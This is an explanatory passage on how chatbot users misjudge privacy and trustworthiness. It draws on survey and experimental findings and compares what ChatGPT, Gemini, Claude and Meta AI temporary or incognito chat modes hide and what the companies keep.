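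The ratings of made-up facts are stronger evidence that users' impressions can be wrong. Participants noticed fewer made-up facts in the university's chatbot than in ChatGPT, but when the researchers asked both systems 50 misleading questions, the university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. This difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the belief that the university's chatbot was more accurate.

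The survey cannot separate the effect of the logo from that of the safeguards, because the university's chatbot had both. People also used the university's chatbot almost entirely for work but used ChatGPT for private matters too, so they may have had more to hide from ChatGPT, although the researchers asked them to answer about work. Among people who used only one of the two, the gap in privacy concerns shrank to 0.70 and the difference in trust disappeared. An experiment could separate the effects of the logo and the safeguards by showing people the same chatbot with and without the logo, varying the real safeguards independently, and recording what people typed.

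### Cues that users miss or misread

Hannig and colleagues interpret their results using the trustworthiness assessment model, which Schlicker and colleagues published in 2025. People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, which are any information they treat as evidence about the system. Users can judge a system accurately only if it makes relevant cues available and they detect and interpret those cues properly.

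The fingerprint is an excellent cue, but attestation fails at detection because the phone checks the fingerprint in the background and most users have never heard of it. Two apps could look identical even if one used a sealed server and the other stored every word. Because people can't perceive the protection, it does nothing to reduce undertrust, and the user of the sealed app might still withhold a symptom and get worse advice.

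A logo or a padlock is easy to notice but may have nothing to do with how well a system protects privacy. The university's logo showed who offered the chatbot but did not show where the text went. Hannig and colleagues advise organisations to prevent such cues from giving a false impression of a system's safeguards, and to tell users about the remaining risks.

Even a genuine protection can lead people to take more risk than it removes. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that people who had more control over whether their answers were published revealed more sensitive information, even when strangers were more likely to see it. They seem to have focused on their control over publication and neglected what others might do with the answers. A prominent "private" badge on a chatbot could have a similar effect if users forgot that web searches, or someone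 nearby reading the screen, could still expose what they type.

### What temporary and incognito chats hide

Private browsing shows how a visible privacy mode can mislead people. A private window stops the browser from keeping a record on the user's computer, but websites, employers and internet providers may still see what the user does. In *Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), Wu, Gupta and colleagues gave 460 people either a browser's explanation of private mode or a vague control text. After reading it, 56% still believed that Google would not save the searches of someone logged in to a Google account, and 27% thought private mode gave more protection from viruses. The browsers' explanations failed to correct most of the misconceptions the researchers tested.

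Google's users sued over the data it collected in Chrome's Incognito mode, and in 2024 the company agreed to delete billions of records and explain the mode more clearly. By then, chatbot companies had begun to offer private modes of their own. The entries for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude follow the companies' descriptions in 2025:

| Mode | What it does for the user | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
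| ChatGPT's Temporary Chat | Stays out of the history, memory and training | A copy for up to 30 days |
| Gemini's temporary chats | Stay out of the history, personalisation and training | A copy for up to 72 hours |
| Claude's incognito chats | Stay out of the history, memory and training | A copy for about 30 days |
| Meta AI's Incognito Chat | Disappears by default | Nothing it can read, if the system works as designed |

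Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that other apps' incognito-style modes "can still see the questions coming in". Those descriptions support this. The other three modes are still useful because they hide a chat from anyone who shares the user's account and keep it out of training. But their providers keep a readable copy for a time, and a court could order them to keep it longer.

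"Incognito" means different things in Claude and Meta AI. Someone who learned from WhatsApp that Meta cannot read an incognito chat would be wrong to expect the same from Claude, and someone who learned from Chrome that incognito modes hide very little might underrate the privacy of Meta's.

Cathcart called Meta's technology "the equivalent" of the end-to-end encryption that protects WhatsApp messages. That reasonably describes who is supposed to be able to read a chat. But Meta notes in its white paper that the two use different technology with different guarantees. A flaw in a server's chip could expose an Incognito Chat, whereas an encrypted message to a friend is never readable on a server.

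The difference between modes within WhatsApp matters more to most users:

| What the user types in WhatsApp | Can Meta read it? |
|---|---|
| A message to a friend | No |
| An ordinary chat with Meta AI | Yes |
| An Incognito Chat | Not if the sealed server works as designed |
| A web search that a private chat sets off | Yes, but without the user's name |

*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) explains that ordinary chats with Meta AI lack the end-to-end encryption that WhatsApp is known for. A user who assumes that everything in the app is encrypted will overtrust these chats. In June 2026 a chain letter spread the opposite mistake among German users, claiming that Meta AI would soon read all private chats unless group administrators changed a setting by Saturday. ntv's *Nein, Meta-KI kann nicht auf Whatsapp-Gruppenchats zugreifen* (2026) reported that the setting was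 real but the claim was nonsense.

Meta's white paper requires WhatsApp to show users when a request goes through Private Processing. That should help with Incognito Chat, but if a sign appears only on protected chats, everyone else has to notice that it is missing. Ordinary chats with Meta AI need an equally plain sign that the company can read them.
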